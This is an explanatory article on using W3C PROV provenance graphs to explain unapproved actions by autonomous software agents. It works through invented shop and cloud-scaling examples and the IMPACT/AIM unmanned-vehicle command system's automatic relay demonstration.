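# Provenance graphs as explanations of what autonomous software agents do without human approval

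## What a provenance graph records about an agent's action

A provenance graph is a directed graph that links data, actions and responsible parties to show how a result came about. The word "provenance" comes from the art trade, where a painting's provenance is its chain of owners. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) recounts how computer scientists first used the word for the origin of data in a database, then extended it to the files and short-lived objects of a whole computer system.

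One use of provenance graphs is to explain what autonomous agents have done. An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as ordering goods or changing a file, without a person approving each one. If a customer or an auditor later asks why the agent took an action, there is no approver who can recall the reasons, so the explanation has to come from what the system recorded.

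How much a person can add to that answer depends on how the work is arranged. If a person approves each action, there is someone to ask, and the approval can be recorded as a separate document. If a person supervises and can intervene, the agent acts unless someone stops it. A supervisor who watched and let the action pass may leave no trace, in which case the record looks the same as if nobody had been watching. If the agent acts alone within permissions set beforehand, the human decision was made earlier, perhaps by weeks, when someone set a rule about what the software may do. Operators set such rules in IMPACT, a prototype command system for unmanned vehicles. Both supervised agents and agents acting alone count as autonomous, because nobody approves their individual steps.

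### A graph of five nodes

The standard vocabulary for these graphs is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body behind many of the web's technical standards, published in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) sets out the data model, and later proposals such as *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extend it to language-model agents. PROV-DM has three node types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message, a car or even an idea.
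- An activity is something done over a stretch of time that uses, changes or produces entities, such as editing a file or driving a car to another city.
- A PROV agent is something that bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another PROV agent does. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

A PROV agent need not be autonomous, or even active. A company that hosts a website qualifies.

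Suppose a small shop runs a program that orders supplies. The program reads a stock report, which lists four boxes of paper, and orders forty more. A graph of this episode needs five nodes, connected by six kinds of edge. The stock report and the purchase order are entities, placing the order is an activity, and the ordering program and the shop are PROV agents.

| Edge | From | To | What it asserts |
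|---|---|---|---|
| used | placing the order | stock report | The activity began to make use of the entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | purchase order | placing the order | The activity produced this new entity |
| wasDerivedFrom | purchase order | stock report | The older entity affected the newer one |
| wasAssociatedWith | placing the order | ordering program | The PROV agent had a role in the activity and some responsibility for it |
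| wasAttributedTo | purchase order | ordering program | The PROV agent bears some responsibility for the entity's existence |
| actedOnBehalfOf | ordering program | shop | One PROV agent worked as the other's delegate |

Every edge runs from an effect back to its source. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) says the arrows "point from the future to the past". Anyone used to flowcharts will at first read the graph backwards, but the direction lets a reader find out why the order exists by starting at the order and following the arrows.

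The remaining core relation, wasInformedBy, joins two activities. If a stock count produced the report, then placing the order wasInformedBy counting the stock, because placing the order used the report that the count generated. The graph can omit what passed between the two activities. In an example from W3C, a driver's payment of a fine was informed by the enforcement of traffic rules, and the ticket is left out.

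To record what set the order off, PROV has a further relation, wasStartedBy, which can link an activity to an entity called its trigger. PROV records what started an activity separately from what the activity used, so an email that both starts a discussion and serves as material for it needs two edges. In the shop, a seven o'clock timer signal might be the trigger and the stock report only an input, or the report might be both, if its arrival started the order. The standard also lets the recorder omit the trigger. In one of W3C's examples, a driver fills the tank after noticing low fuel, and the record doesn't specify whether a warning light, the gauge or a badly running engine prompted this. Even when the record names a trigger, it doesn't establish whether the action would have happened without it.

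Similarly, actedOnBehalfOf edges record who acted for whom, but not how much responsibility each party bears. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them are responsible in some way. An investigator can use these edges to list the parties to an unapproved purchase, but not to divide the blame among them.

### Versions and derivations

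The shop's stock report is a file that the counting program overwrites every morning. If the graph has only one node for that file, by Tuesday it will wrongly show that Monday's order depended on Tuesday's count, because Monday's order used the file and Tuesday's count generated it.

PROV avoids this by keeping an entity's attributes fixed for as long as the entity exists. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) describes a thing that changes as several entities, each with its own identifier and lifetime. Monday's and Tuesday's versions of a report become two nodes, and the specializationOf relation can link both to the file in general. Security researchers, who trace attacks through records of processes and files, do the same. Ordinary provenance graphs lack the order of events, according to *vCause* (2026), so versioned graphs add a new node whenever an entity's state changes.

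Separate versions do not remove every false path. For example, an ordering program might run all day as one activity. At nine it sends a summary to a bookkeeping program, which finishes at ten. A supplier's program starts at three in the afternoon and sends the ordering program a new price list. Bookkeeping wasInformedBy ordering, and ordering wasInformedBy the supplier's program, but the price list cannot have affected bookkeeping that finished at ten. De Nies uses a similar case to show that wasInformedBy is not transitive, and PROV has no rule that makes wasDerivedFrom transitive either. Following a chain of edges backwards therefore yields possible explanations, some of which the timing rules out. Timestamps are only partly useful for ruling them out, because different systems' clocks may disagree. PROV's rules constrain the order of events (an entity's generation comes before its use,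 for instance) and do not assume a single timeline.

The wasDerivedFrom edge needs the most care, because an activity can use A and generate B without B being derived from A. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it. The painting session used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture would not normally count as derived from that paint. A derivation requires both use followed by generation and some influence of A on B, and W3C deliberately leaves open how to establish that influence. If the shop's program also opened a weather forecast before ordering, the graph would gain a used edge to the forecast, but that edge would not show whether the forecast changed the order.

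The rule a recorder uses to draw these edges can change what the graph means. Reynolds, García-Domínguez and Bencomo (2020), in *Automated Provenance Graphs for models@run.time*, built a recorder for programs that consult a simplified description of their own state as they run. It at first connected everything an activity generated to everything the activity had used, which made the graph so dense that they found it hard to understand. They then narrowed wasDerivedFrom so that it linked each entity only to its own previous version. Under this rule, the shop's purchase order would have no derivation edge to the stock report. Because the same label can mean "contributed to" in one version of a tool and "replaced" in the next, a reader has to find out which meaning applies before drawing conclusions from the graph.

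### What a log leaves out

Most systems already keep a log, which lists events in chronological order. The shop's log might show the stock report at 07:00, a discount offer from a supplier at 07:01 and the order at 07:02. A manager reading this will suspect the discount offer, but the only evidence in the log is that the offer came before the order. A provenance graph would have a "used" edge to the offer if the program had opened it and the recorder had captured that.

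*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, draws the line in the same place: a log tells a reader what happened, a graph what depended on what. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) puts the contrast into symbols. Take a run of events v₁, …, vₙ. The sequence graph has one edge from each event to the next, E_T = {(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) : 1 ≤ i < n}, so a run of a thousand events always has 999 edges, whatever the agent did. The influence graph keeps those edges and adds a set of provenance edges, E_P, under four rules:

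1. A write to a piece of stored state connects to a later read of it.
2. A tool result that returned an identifier, such as a transaction number, connects to a later tool call that contains the identifier. (A tool here is a function or program that the agent can call.)
3. Tool calls connect to the message that issued them.
4. Each tool call connects to its own result.

Some of these rules provide stronger evidence of a connection than others. The software running the agent logs both the write and the read, so linking them only requires looking them up. A matching identifier shows that the same value appeared in two places, which is good evidence of a connection, but the agent could have got the value elsewhere.

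The influence graph still contains the plain sequence edges, so a reader has to check an edge's type before treating it as a dependency. *GRADE* (2026) draws no edge between consecutive steps that exchanged nothing.

A graph differs from a log in its links, which a log can supply if its entries carry the right identifiers, but often they don't. Aryan and Ekaputra write in *Semantic Provenance for Agentic Coding* that text logs and structured traces of coding agents record events but rarely encode stable links from which to reconstruct causes. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) calls an agent's transcript that never names the outcome it affected "only a pile of logs". It is discussing agent-written code, where the transcript is kept in one place and the saved change in another, with nothing to connect the two.

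A missing edge warrants as much suspicion as a present one, because PROV permits partial records. In the running example in W3C's primer, a newspaper publishes the origins of an article without its editorial process, and a chart maker leaves out the software it used. So the absence of an edge to the discount offer rules out the offer as an influence only if the recorder would have recorded the program reading it.

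### What happens inside the model

Another way to explain an action is to inspect the component that chose it. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020), which deals with plans that machines make for human operators, notes that most earlier work on explainable planning inspected the planning algorithm. The paper instead uses the plan's provenance to assess how far the plan relies on particular actors, sources and assumptions, and how sensitive it is to changes in the world. An operator can ask these questions without knowing how the planner searches.

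The division is sharper with a neural network. If a language model writes the shop's orders, the graph can hold the model's instructions, the stock report, the supplier's offer, the model's version number and the resulting order. But it represents everything between the inputs and the order as a single activity node. Only methods that examine the network's internal computation directly can show how the four remaining boxes and the discount each affected the order. If the model also writes a rationale, the graph records it as another generated entity, with edges that show which run produced it but not whether it is accurate.

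PROV lets the recorder attach a plan to an association. A plan is an entity that sets out the steps a PROV agent intended to follow. The shop's reorder rule (when fewer than five boxes remain, order forty) could be recorded as a plan, and an investigator could check Monday's order against it. For a program that only applies the rule, this comes close to a full explanation. A language model's plan would be its written instructions, and the check would show only whether the order conformed to them.

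Inspecting the model, by contrast, can miss errors in its input. If someone miscounted the paper, the network may have worked correctly, and an investigator finds the mistake by following the graph's edges back to the count.

### Recording and reconstruction

Software can record the edges of a provenance graph while the agent runs, or an investigator can infer them later from the evidence that survives. Recording them during operation requires instrumentation, which is code added to or around a system to record what it does, and somebody has to decide in advance what to capture. *Wherefore Art Thou?* (2026), on finding bugs in running software, reviews the options and finds drawbacks in each. Developers usually decide beforehand where to put log statements, and the statements hold limited information. Recording everything slows the system prohibitively. Recording a random sample of runs means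 waiting until one happens to capture a complete chain of evidence.

Security analysts have long reconstructed events after the fact. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (2025) counts dozens of works that extract provenance from stored logs to piece together an intrusion or find the root cause of a failure. For autonomous agents, *Auditable Agents* (2026) considers a case in which an agent sends an email and the recipient reports it as a leak the next day. If the system signed and stored a trace at the time, the auditor can query it to reconstruct the steps that led to the email. If not, the auditor must work from whatever evidence remains, which may be split among several parties. The paper's experiments with missing logs partly recovered what was done and who was responsible.

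Running the agent again is a poor substitute for either. *Wherefore Art Thou?* points out that tools that reproduce software failures guarantee only that the failure reappears, not that it has the same cause. *Agentic process evidence* observes that the same request to a language-model agent can take a different path on the next run, so the failure may not reappear at all.

Recorded and reconstructed edges look the same in a drawn graph. *ExecWeave* (2026) warns that people naturally read a line from a tool to a process as evidence that the tool caused what the process did. It therefore attaches supporting observations to its cross-layer edges and marks the inferred and non-causal ones. *GRADE* grades each dependency edge by whether the system observed it, the application disclosed it or someone added it based on an assumption. The shop's edge from placing the order to the stock report could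 be any of these. The operating system may have registered the program opening the file, the program may have reported opening it, or an investigator may have added the edge because the program opens that file on other mornings.

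## How explanations of an incident and of a scenario are built

A manager who wants to know why the shop ordered forty boxes of paper needs two or three sentences, but the provenance graph may hold thousands of nodes. A person or program has to choose which nodes to include in the answer. The choice depends on whether the manager is asking about one event or a longer stretch of activity.

As a working definition, an incident-based explanation accounts for one action or event by following the record back from it. It suits questions like "Why did the program order forty boxes on Monday?" or, in a command system, "Why did that vehicle leave its task to act as a communications relay?" A scenario-based explanation accounts for a whole episode or run by selecting, grouping or comparing many recorded events. It suits questions like "How did the program cope with the week of the stocktake?"

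In AI safety, "incident" often has a narrower meaning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the word for events in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm, such as an unauthorised purchase. An incident-based explanation can start from any recorded event, harmful or not, but people most want one for harmful events. Ezell and colleagues note that existing incident reports rely largely on public data, which excludes an agent's browser history and its chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes out before it acts). An investigator with only the public report has very little evidence for tracing the event's causes.

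### Following the record back from one event

Let V be the nodes of a provenance graph and E its edges, where each edge (x, y) runs from an effect x to a source y. The ancestors of x are all the nodes that the arrows lead to from x:

A(x) = {y ∈ V : a path leads from x to y}

An incident-based explanation of x is a readable account of some part of A(x). A program can produce one in six steps:

1. Choose the event, and find the node that stands for it or for its result.
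2. Collect the ancestors. Follow every arrow from that node, then every arrow from the nodes it leads to, and so on, visiting no node twice.
3. Apply a stopping rule while collecting, so that the walk doesn't run back to the beginning of the record.
4. Prune the result, removing nodes that the timing rules out and nodes that the reader doesn't need.
5. Put the remaining nodes in order of time.
6. Turn them into sentences with templates, which are sentences with gaps for names, times and values.

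In an invented example, a retailer's website runs on a pool of rented machines. Every minute, a scaling agent reads the latest load figure (the share of the pool's capacity in use), the threshold above which it should add machines, the current list of machines in the pool, and the cloud provider's price list. It then resizes the pool or leaves it alone. At 14:03, the latest load figure is 91% and the threshold is 85%, and the agent adds two machines.

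The graph of this event has twelve nodes connected by thirteen edges. Five nodes are entities: the new pool of eight machines, the old pool of six, the load reading, the threshold and the price list. Three are activities: the scaling agent's 14:03 check, the 14:02 load measurement and the 3 March configuration change that set the threshold. The other four are PROV agents: the scaling agent, the monitoring program, an engineer and the cloud provider.

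| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| pool of eight | wasGeneratedBy | 14:03 check |
| pool of eight | wasDerivedFrom | pool of six |
| 14:03 check | used | pool of six |
| 14:03 check | used | load reading |
| 14:03 check | used | threshold |
| 14:03 check | used | price list |
| 14:03 check | wasAssociatedWith | scaling agent |
| load reading | wasGeneratedBy | 14:02 measurement |
| 14:02 measurement | used | pool of six |
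| 14:02 measurement | wasAssociatedWith | monitoring program |
| threshold | wasGeneratedBy | change of settings |
| change of settings | wasAssociatedWith | engineer |
| price list | wasAttributedTo | cloud provider |

The backward walk starts at the pool of eight. The first step reaches the 14:03 check and the pool of six. The second reaches the load reading, the threshold, the price list and the scaling agent. The third reaches the 14:02 measurement, the change of settings and the cloud provider, and the fourth reaches the monitoring program and the engineer.

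The walk returns both the price list and the load reading. Both are two steps from the start, and a "used" edge connects each to the same check. The recorder in this example did not record a trigger, so the graph does not show which input set off the change. Anyone who knows what scaling agents are for will guess that it was the load, but only a counterfactual test could show whether the price list mattered.

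#### Where to stop

The walk above stopped at the pool of six because its rule was to stop at the previous version of the thing being explained. A check at 09:12 might have produced that pool from a pool of five, which an earlier check had produced from yet another version. Without a stopping rule, the walk would continue through every change to the pool since the retailer installed the agent, collecting the load readings and price lists behind each one.

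A different rule, such as a limit of two steps, would keep the walk short, but it would leave out the engineer who set the threshold, and an investigator may care more about that decision than about anything that happened at 14:03. A limit of one hour would also leave out the engineer, because the settings had been changed months earlier. The price-list branch ended at the cloud provider without any rule, because the graph doesn't include the provider's own records.

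#### What to cut and how to word the rest

Pruning an explanation depends on what the reader already knows. An operator who asks about the new machines at 14:10 knows which program measures load, so the explanation can leave out the monitoring program. Removing the price list would also make the explanation simpler, but it would mean assuming, without a test, that prices played no part.

*Explainable Autonomy* (2018) offers some evidence for keeping the extra candidate reason. In the online study it describes, explanations that gave several possible reasons in few words served operators best. A program that has to shorten an explanation could therefore trim the wording before it drops a possible reason.

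With the remaining nodes in order of time, the templates might produce this:

> On 3 March an engineer set the load threshold to 85%. At 14:02 the load was 91%. At 14:03 the scaling agent increased the pool from six machines to eight, after reading the load, the threshold and the price list.

The word "after" avoids implying a cause that nobody has established. If the template rendered every "used" edge as "because of", the explanation would be that the agent added machines because of the price list.

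In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) generated explanations from the provenance of two real kinds of decision: a bank's decisions on credit card applications and a local authority's allocation of school places. Their software queries a decision's provenance for the relevant data, then inserts the data into an explanation plan, which sets out how to construct the text. They decided against using generative AI for the wording because it sometimes produces false or biased statements. Organisations have a legal duty to explain such decisions, so the text must be precise and not misleading.

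Domain experts first list every explanation that the law or the business requires, and engineers then build each one, which can take as little as two hours per sentence. A parent whose question is on the list gets a precise answer about their own child's application, but there is no plan for answering questions that nobody anticipated.

*But Why?* (Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues, 2018) describes a more general method for AIM (Allied IMPACT), the multinational command system that grew out of IMPACT. The program starts from any PROV agent or entity in the record and follows its relations recursively, so nobody has to know beforehand how the system's parts depend on each other. This helps when agents act without approval, because the actions people ask about are often ones they didn't foresee. The explanations are probably blander, though, because the same few templates have to describe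 every kind of event.

### Following effects forward

The same graph can show what an event led to. The program reads every arrow in reverse and collects the descendants of a node y:

D(y) = {x ∈ V : y ∈ A(x)}

Suppose that at 14:10 the retailer's accounting program reads the new pool of eight and the price list and produces a higher cost forecast. At 14:11 a budget program reads the forecast and sends the finance manager a warning. Following the graph forward from the pool leads to the forecast and then the warning, so the finance manager can learn that the warning stems from a change no person approved.

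The walk also reaches much that the finance manager doesn't want. The monitoring program measures load across whichever machines are in the pool, so every reading taken while the pool has eight machines descends from the 14:03 change, as does every check that uses one of those readings. In a system with feedback like this, nearly everything that happens later is a descendant, so forward walks need a stopping rule at least as much as backward ones do.

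A forward walk is also useful when an input turns out to be wrong. If the cloud provider admits that the price list it issued at six that morning contained an error, a forward walk from that list returns every check made since then, nearly five hundred by 14:03. Most of those checks did not change the pool. All of the actions returned are candidates for re-examination, but the error may have changed far fewer of them.

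Some programs pass values along the graph's edges, so a reader can see both what depends on a source and how much. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* describes an automated planner, SHOP3, modified to output the dependencies behind each plan, which the software then converts into PROV. The assessment uses ideas from truth maintenance systems, which track the assumptions behind each conclusion. For the retailer, such a program could show how much of the cost forecast would still be supported without the price list.

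Wark and colleagues combined forward and backward tracing in AIM. A change to an intelligence report could affect several vehicles, and the operator might notice only the last effect. The program could trace the change forward to its consequences, or work back from an altered output to explain why it had changed.

### Building the account of a whole hour

A scenario-based explanation has no single starting node, so its author chooses a time window or a goal. The author also groups the low-level activities, keeps the turning points and, where possible, compares the run with others, and each of these choices can change the explanation.

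Between 14:00 and 15:00, the retailer's system takes sixty load readings and the scaling agent makes sixty checks. Together with the measurements that produced the readings, these make at least 180 nodes. The agent changes the pool three times. The increase at 14:03 brings the load down to 68%. The load then climbs again and passes the threshold at 14:24, and at 14:27 the agent adds two more machines, making ten. At 14:49, after the load has fallen to 38%, the agent removes four.

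#### Choosing the window

A time window is easy to apply, but it can exclude relevant earlier events. In this example, at 13:58, two minutes before the window opens, the retailer's marketing program emailed customers about a sale. Selecting events by goal, such as keeping the site responsive during the sale, would include the email and leave out unrelated activity in the same hour, but it requires knowing the goal. If the agent's instructions state the goal, the record may contain it. Otherwise the author of the account has to infer it, and a wrong guess affects everything selected afterwards.

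The backward walk from 14:03 would also have missed the email. The web servers record visits but not what prompted them, so the graph has no path from the load reading to the email.

#### Grouping

Grouping replaces many nodes with one. If g(v) is the group that contains node v, the grouped graph has these edges:

E_g = {(g(x), g(y)) : (x, y) ∈ E and g(x) ≠ g(y)}

An arrow joins two groups if any member of the first had an arrow to any member of the second. This keeps every real connection between groups, but it can suggest connections that don't exist, because one arrow may enter a group at one member while another leaves from an unrelated member.

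The obvious way to group the retailer's hour, by type of activity, creates a loop. One group, "measuring load", holds all the measurements and their readings, and the other, "adjusting the pool", holds all the checks and the pools they produced. The checks used the readings, so an arrow runs from adjusting to measuring, and the measurements used the pools, so another runs back. A reader can't tell what came first. Grouping by phase avoids this, because if one group holds everything up to the first increase, the next everything from there to the second, and so on, every arrow between groups runs from later to earlier.

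Programmers can also group activities as they are recorded. Reynolds and colleagues do this with "activity scopes", which mark the high-level activities behind each decision and reduce the work of adding instrumentation. These groups reflect what the programmer thought the software was doing, which is usually better informed than an analyst's guess, but the programmer has to choose them before anyone knows what question will come up.

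#### Keeping the turning points

A simple rule for finding turning points is to keep only the activities that changed something. Of the sixty checks, this rule keeps the three at 14:03, 14:27 and 14:49.

Two of the dropped checks belong in the explanation. At 14:25 and 14:26 the agent read a load above the threshold but added nothing. Earlier, it had responded to the first high reading at once, but this time it waited for the third. A second rule that keeps every reading above the threshold would show the delay.

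An incident-based explanation would probably not reveal the failure to act. The backward walk from the pool of ten machines never reaches the 14:25 and 14:26 checks, because the 14:27 check used nothing they produced. A failure to act leaves no result to start a walk from, and no later result can be traced back to it. People who investigate an agent's omissions therefore need an account of the whole episode and a turning-point rule that covers more than changes.

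#### Comparing with other runs

The last step is to set the hour beside another one. In the same hour a week earlier, say, the load peaked at 78% and the pool stayed at six machines. The finished account might read:

> Between 14:00 and 15:00, the scaling agent checked the load sixty times and resized the pool three times. The load passed the 85% threshold at 14:02, and a minute later the agent increased the pool from six machines to eight. The load passed the threshold again at 14:24. The agent made no change at its next two checks, then increased the pool to ten machines at 14:27. At 14:49, with the load down to 38%, it reduced the pool to six. In the same hour a week earlier, the load peaked at 78% and the agent made no changes.

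The manager can see from the comparison that this hour was unusual, which neither backward walk could have shown. But the comparison does not identify the cause, because two afternoons a week apart differ in many ways besides the sale email.

This account also omits things that the incident-based explanation included. It leaves out the engineer who set the threshold, because that happened in March. It also leaves out the price list, because the agent read the same version at all sixty checks, so neither turning-point rule selects it. A manager who wants to know who was responsible for the threshold still has to choose one of the three changes and trace back from it.

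Some tools leave the selection to the reader. The armed forces have long held after-action reviews, in which a team goes over a completed mission. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a tool for such reviews when the teammates are a human and an AI. The user can replay the mission on video from each teammate's point of view and ask a chat interface, which runs on the language model GPT-4, about the AI's experiences. The user can find a delay that no rule was written to detect, but has to spend time on the replay and know roughly what to look for. The chat answers are generated text, so they carry the risk that led Huynh and colleagues to use fixed plans.

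### Turning a subgraph into a narrative

The account of the 14:03 change was short enough to be readable in chronological order. A chronological list of forty nodes is tedious, and cutting sentences from it can leave references to things the text never introduced.

The developers of AIM used rhetorical structure theory (RST), which describes a text by the role each part plays in relation to another part. The central part is the nucleus, and a part that supports it is a satellite. A satellite can have satellites of its own, so the text forms a tree. Wark and colleagues use five roles: preparation, background, elaboration, continuation and conclusion. The roles also determine the order of the parts.

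Their program builds the tree by starting at the PROV agent or entity of interest and following its relations recursively. Each level down gives more information about whatever influenced the level above. For the scaling agent, one possible tree is:

- Nucleus: At 14:03 the scaling agent increased the pool from six machines to eight.
  - Background: The agent adds machines when the load passes a threshold, currently 85%.
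    - Elaboration: An engineer set the threshold on 3 March.
  - Elaboration: The latest load reading was 91%.
    - Elaboration: The monitoring program took the reading at 14:02.
  - Elaboration: The agent had also read the price list.
    - Elaboration: The cloud provider issued the list at 06:00.
  - Continuation: At 14:10 the cost forecast rose.

A program can shorten this text by cutting branches from the bottom. Removing the third level leaves five sentences that still make sense together, and removing the second as well leaves only the nucleus, which makes sense alone. The program must never remove a part while keeping its satellites. If it cut the background sentence but kept the one about the engineer, the reader would wonder which threshold the engineer had set.

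The graph has a "used" edge from the check to the threshold, but no edge means "adds machines when the load passes". The designer of the narrative added that in the background sentence. *Autonomous decision provenance as a requirement for building trust* (Lange, 2022) presents such additions as the purpose of the method, in which rhetorical structure graphs add knowledge of the application and of presentation to PROV's spare data model. Readers probably understand the result better, but they can't tell which sentences came from the record and which from the designer. In this tree, the designer's sentence is also the one that makes the load look like the reason for the change. If an engineer had since altered the agent to respond to prices, the record would look the same and the background sentence would be wrong.

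A coherent text can also leave out something important. Cunningham, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues (2019), in *Provenance narratives and visualisation to support understanding and trust*, acknowledge that this can happen with the spoken narratives in AIM. A large graph may need heavy cutting to fit the time an operator has, and the cuts may remove details that would have helped the operator decide how far to trust a result.

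They therefore built an interactive timeline on the same tree. In its first pass, their program goes through the RST tree and can score each PROV agent and entity by its depth and position, which gives a basis for filtering. In its second pass, it attaches everything else the provenance records hold about each item, so readers can hover over or click on an item to see details missing from the summary. Each agent or object has its own row on the screen, with boxes that describe who did what to whom.

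An analyst first sees a collapsed view of the scenario's outcome and the agents that started it. Clicking on an activity in a person's row reveals the systems involved, and clicking again reveals the messages that passed between them. This suits a scenario better than fixed text because the analyst can open only the few minutes that look odd. Cunningham and colleagues called the work preliminary and did not yet know how well it would work on very large graphs.

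In the tree above, the price list is on the same level as the load reading, so a filter based on depth scores keeps both or drops both. To rank one above the other, a designer needs knowledge from outside the graph, like that in the background sentence.

AIM also varies the length of its narratives. Its program estimates what the operator needs from a model of the operator's workload and previous use of the system, and collapses the tree to match. Two people who ask about the same event can therefore get different explanations, both faithful to the record. The graph doesn't show which version an operator received, so it isn't enough for someone who later investigates what the operator knew at the time. The system would also have to save the explanation, as an entity with its own time and sources.

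## Demonstrations in a prototype command system

Researchers could use IMPACT, the prototype command system, to try such explanations on software that redirects vehicles without human approval. Controlling a single unmanned vehicle often takes several people, but IMPACT's designers wanted one operator to supervise a team of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that the approach worked well for managing a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. Allied IMPACT (AIM), the multinational version, later extended the same kind of control to some real vehicles.

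An operator who looks after a dozen vehicles can't watch each one closely. When one suddenly changes course, the operator may not know what situation the vehicle was in or which part of the software redirected it. American navy and Australian defence researchers, including Lange, added provenance recording to the system so that operators could get answers to such questions during a mission.

### Plays and working agreements

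Operators call "plays" rather than steer the vehicles themselves. A play is a ready-made assignment, such as inspecting a point or watching over another vehicle, and the operator can add constraints to it, such as requiring the vehicle to carry a certain sensor. One program then recommends vehicles and another plans the routes. The operator sees the best solution first but can pick a different one.

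Four components matter for the cases below:

- Fusion is the operator's screen, with the map, the playbook and the controls for calling plays.
- The task manager keeps a list of things to be done. It creates tasks from events in the system and from the operator's chat messages, and it can fill in a play's settings in advance.
- The plan monitor checks the health of each mission. It keeps a runtime model, a simplified description of the system's state that it updates as it runs, and reacts when a value in the model breaks a limit.
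- COMPACT, the policy checker, watches the aircraft and sends a warning when one of them breaks a rule or is about to, such as by entering a restricted zone.

A working agreement is a setting in the task manager that the operator chooses beforehand to specify which tasks the software may carry out alone. For example, if the task manager creates a task to reroute an aircraft, the software executes it at once when the agreement covers rerouting; otherwise, the task waits on the operator's list.

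Anyone investigating an unapproved reroute would therefore want to see the working agreement as it stood at the time. In PROV, a recorder could attach the agreement as a plan to the task manager's part in the action. However, the developers don't mention working agreements when they describe their example graphs.

IMPACT reaches some real vehicles through MAPLE, a ground control system with its own operators and pilots, and someone on the MAPLE side must approve every mission that IMPACT plans. Someone there may therefore have approved a reroute that looks fully automatic in IMPACT. IMPACT's provenance graph will not contain that approval unless it comes back to IMPACT as a message.

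### Recording from the message hub

Adding instrumentation to every component would have been laborious, so the developers treated the components as black boxes. They could do this because the components communicate through a central data hub. Each component publishes messages to the hub and subscribes to the kinds of message it needs. The recording works as follows:

1. A component publishes a message. It might contain a vehicle's position, the details of a task, a new restricted zone or a warning.
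2. The provenance service, which subscribes to the hub like any other component, receives the message. It listens to all of the traffic.
3. The service checks whether the message is of a kind that the developers marked as interesting. If not, it records nothing.
4. For an interesting message, it creates the matching PROV nodes and edges in memory, using an existing PROV library for the Python programming language.
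5. It can then save the graph as a file or draw it.

For an ordinary play call, the graph has an activity for the call and an entity for the resulting mission. The mission has a derivation edge to the set of solutions the software proposed, and attribution edges to the operator and the chosen aircraft, Falcon-41. An investigator can see that the operator had proposed solutions to choose from. However, the graph uses the same kind of edge for the operator and the aircraft, even though only the operator made a decision.

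Because the service runs alongside the mission, an operator can ask about an event minutes after it happens. Most earlier work on judging data by its provenance built the graph after the program finished.

The approach also suited a system with many owners. Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*, count 22 components from 14 organisations in AIM. With a listener at the hub, one team could do all the recording, whereas recording inside each component would have required all 14 organisations to change their code and agree on what to record.

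The drawback is that the listener receives only messages. When a warning arrives, the plan monitor updates its runtime model and chooses a response. The hub carries only the warning and the resulting request, so the service receives no information about the steps between them.

Even the edge between the warning and the request depends partly on outside knowledge, because a published message shows which component sent it but not which subscribers acted on it. The service can draw a "used" edge from the plan monitor's response to the warning only if the later request refers to the warning, or if a developer who knows the software has written a rule that this kind of request answers that kind of warning. Such a rule is reliable when there is one warning at a time. If two aircraft are about to leave radio range within the same few seconds, the service could connect a request to the wrong warning.

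The group later moved to provenance templates, which are pieces of PROV graph with blanks in place of particular names and values. A template for a policy violation might contain a checker, a vehicle, a rule and a warning, already joined by the right edges, and the service would only have to fill in "Falcon-42" and the time. Developers can inspect the structure of the record in one place, without reading the code that handles each message. Templates also help a program that writes explanations, because every violation record has the same structure and the vehicle is always in the same place.

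Templates don't help with messages that never reach the hub. They can also make an edge look better supported than it is. If a template links every reroute to a warning, the graph will show a warning behind every reroute, including one that the software started for another reason.

### The communications relay

The group's main demonstration concerns an unmanned aircraft with the job of shadowing a suspected hostile platform (a vehicle or vessel). The events ran in this order:

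1. The aircraft followed the platform and approached the edge of its communications range.
2. The policy checker predicted that the aircraft would break the rule about staying in range, and sent a warning.
3. The plan monitor received the warning and requested a communications relay, which would let the aircraft continue its task.
4. The task manager responded by calling an automated play for the relay.
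5. The system re-tasked another vehicle, which had been performing a background behaviour, to pass signals between the aircraft and the control station.

The operator sees only the last event, in which a vehicle leaves its task without a human command. The operator can then ask the system why it deployed a relay.

The program answers by finding the PROV activity that represents the relay and following its edges back. The table shows one possible path, with the edges written in words.

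| The walk reaches | By this connection | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The relay play | The re-tasking used it | The vehicle moved in order to carry out a play |
| The task manager's call | It generated the play | Software called the play, and the operator did not |
| The relay request | The task manager's call used it | The plan monitor had asked for a relay |
| The range warning | The plan monitor's response used it | The policy checker expected the aircraft to leave range |
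| The shadowing mission | The plan monitor's response used it | The aircraft had a task that the system was trying to preserve |

Put in order of time, the result might read:

An unmanned aircraft was shadowing a suspected hostile platform when the policy checker predicted that the aircraft would leave communications range. The plan monitor requested a relay to keep the aircraft on its task, and the task manager called a relay play. The system then re-tasked a second vehicle to act as the relay.

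The operator learns that the change began with a different vehicle, which neither the second vehicle's own history nor its position on the map would have shown. The operator also learns which components to check if the relay was a bad idea. If the range prediction was wrong, the fault lies with the policy checker or the data it received. If the prediction was right but the aircraft's task wasn't worth a second vehicle, the operator would examine the plan monitor's response.

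The program could also present the result through a virtual human narrator with maps and video. The developers expected narration to help most when an operator has to switch attention to an unfamiliar situation. They thought an ordinary display might work better for someone already following the aircraft.

The explanation does not show why the system picked that particular vehicle. IMPACT's allocation software compares the state of the available vehicles with the constraints on the play. If its recommendation passes through the hub, the graph can show that the software recommended this vehicle. But the comparison with the other vehicles happens inside the component, so the walk does not help an operator who thinks a closer vehicle was free.

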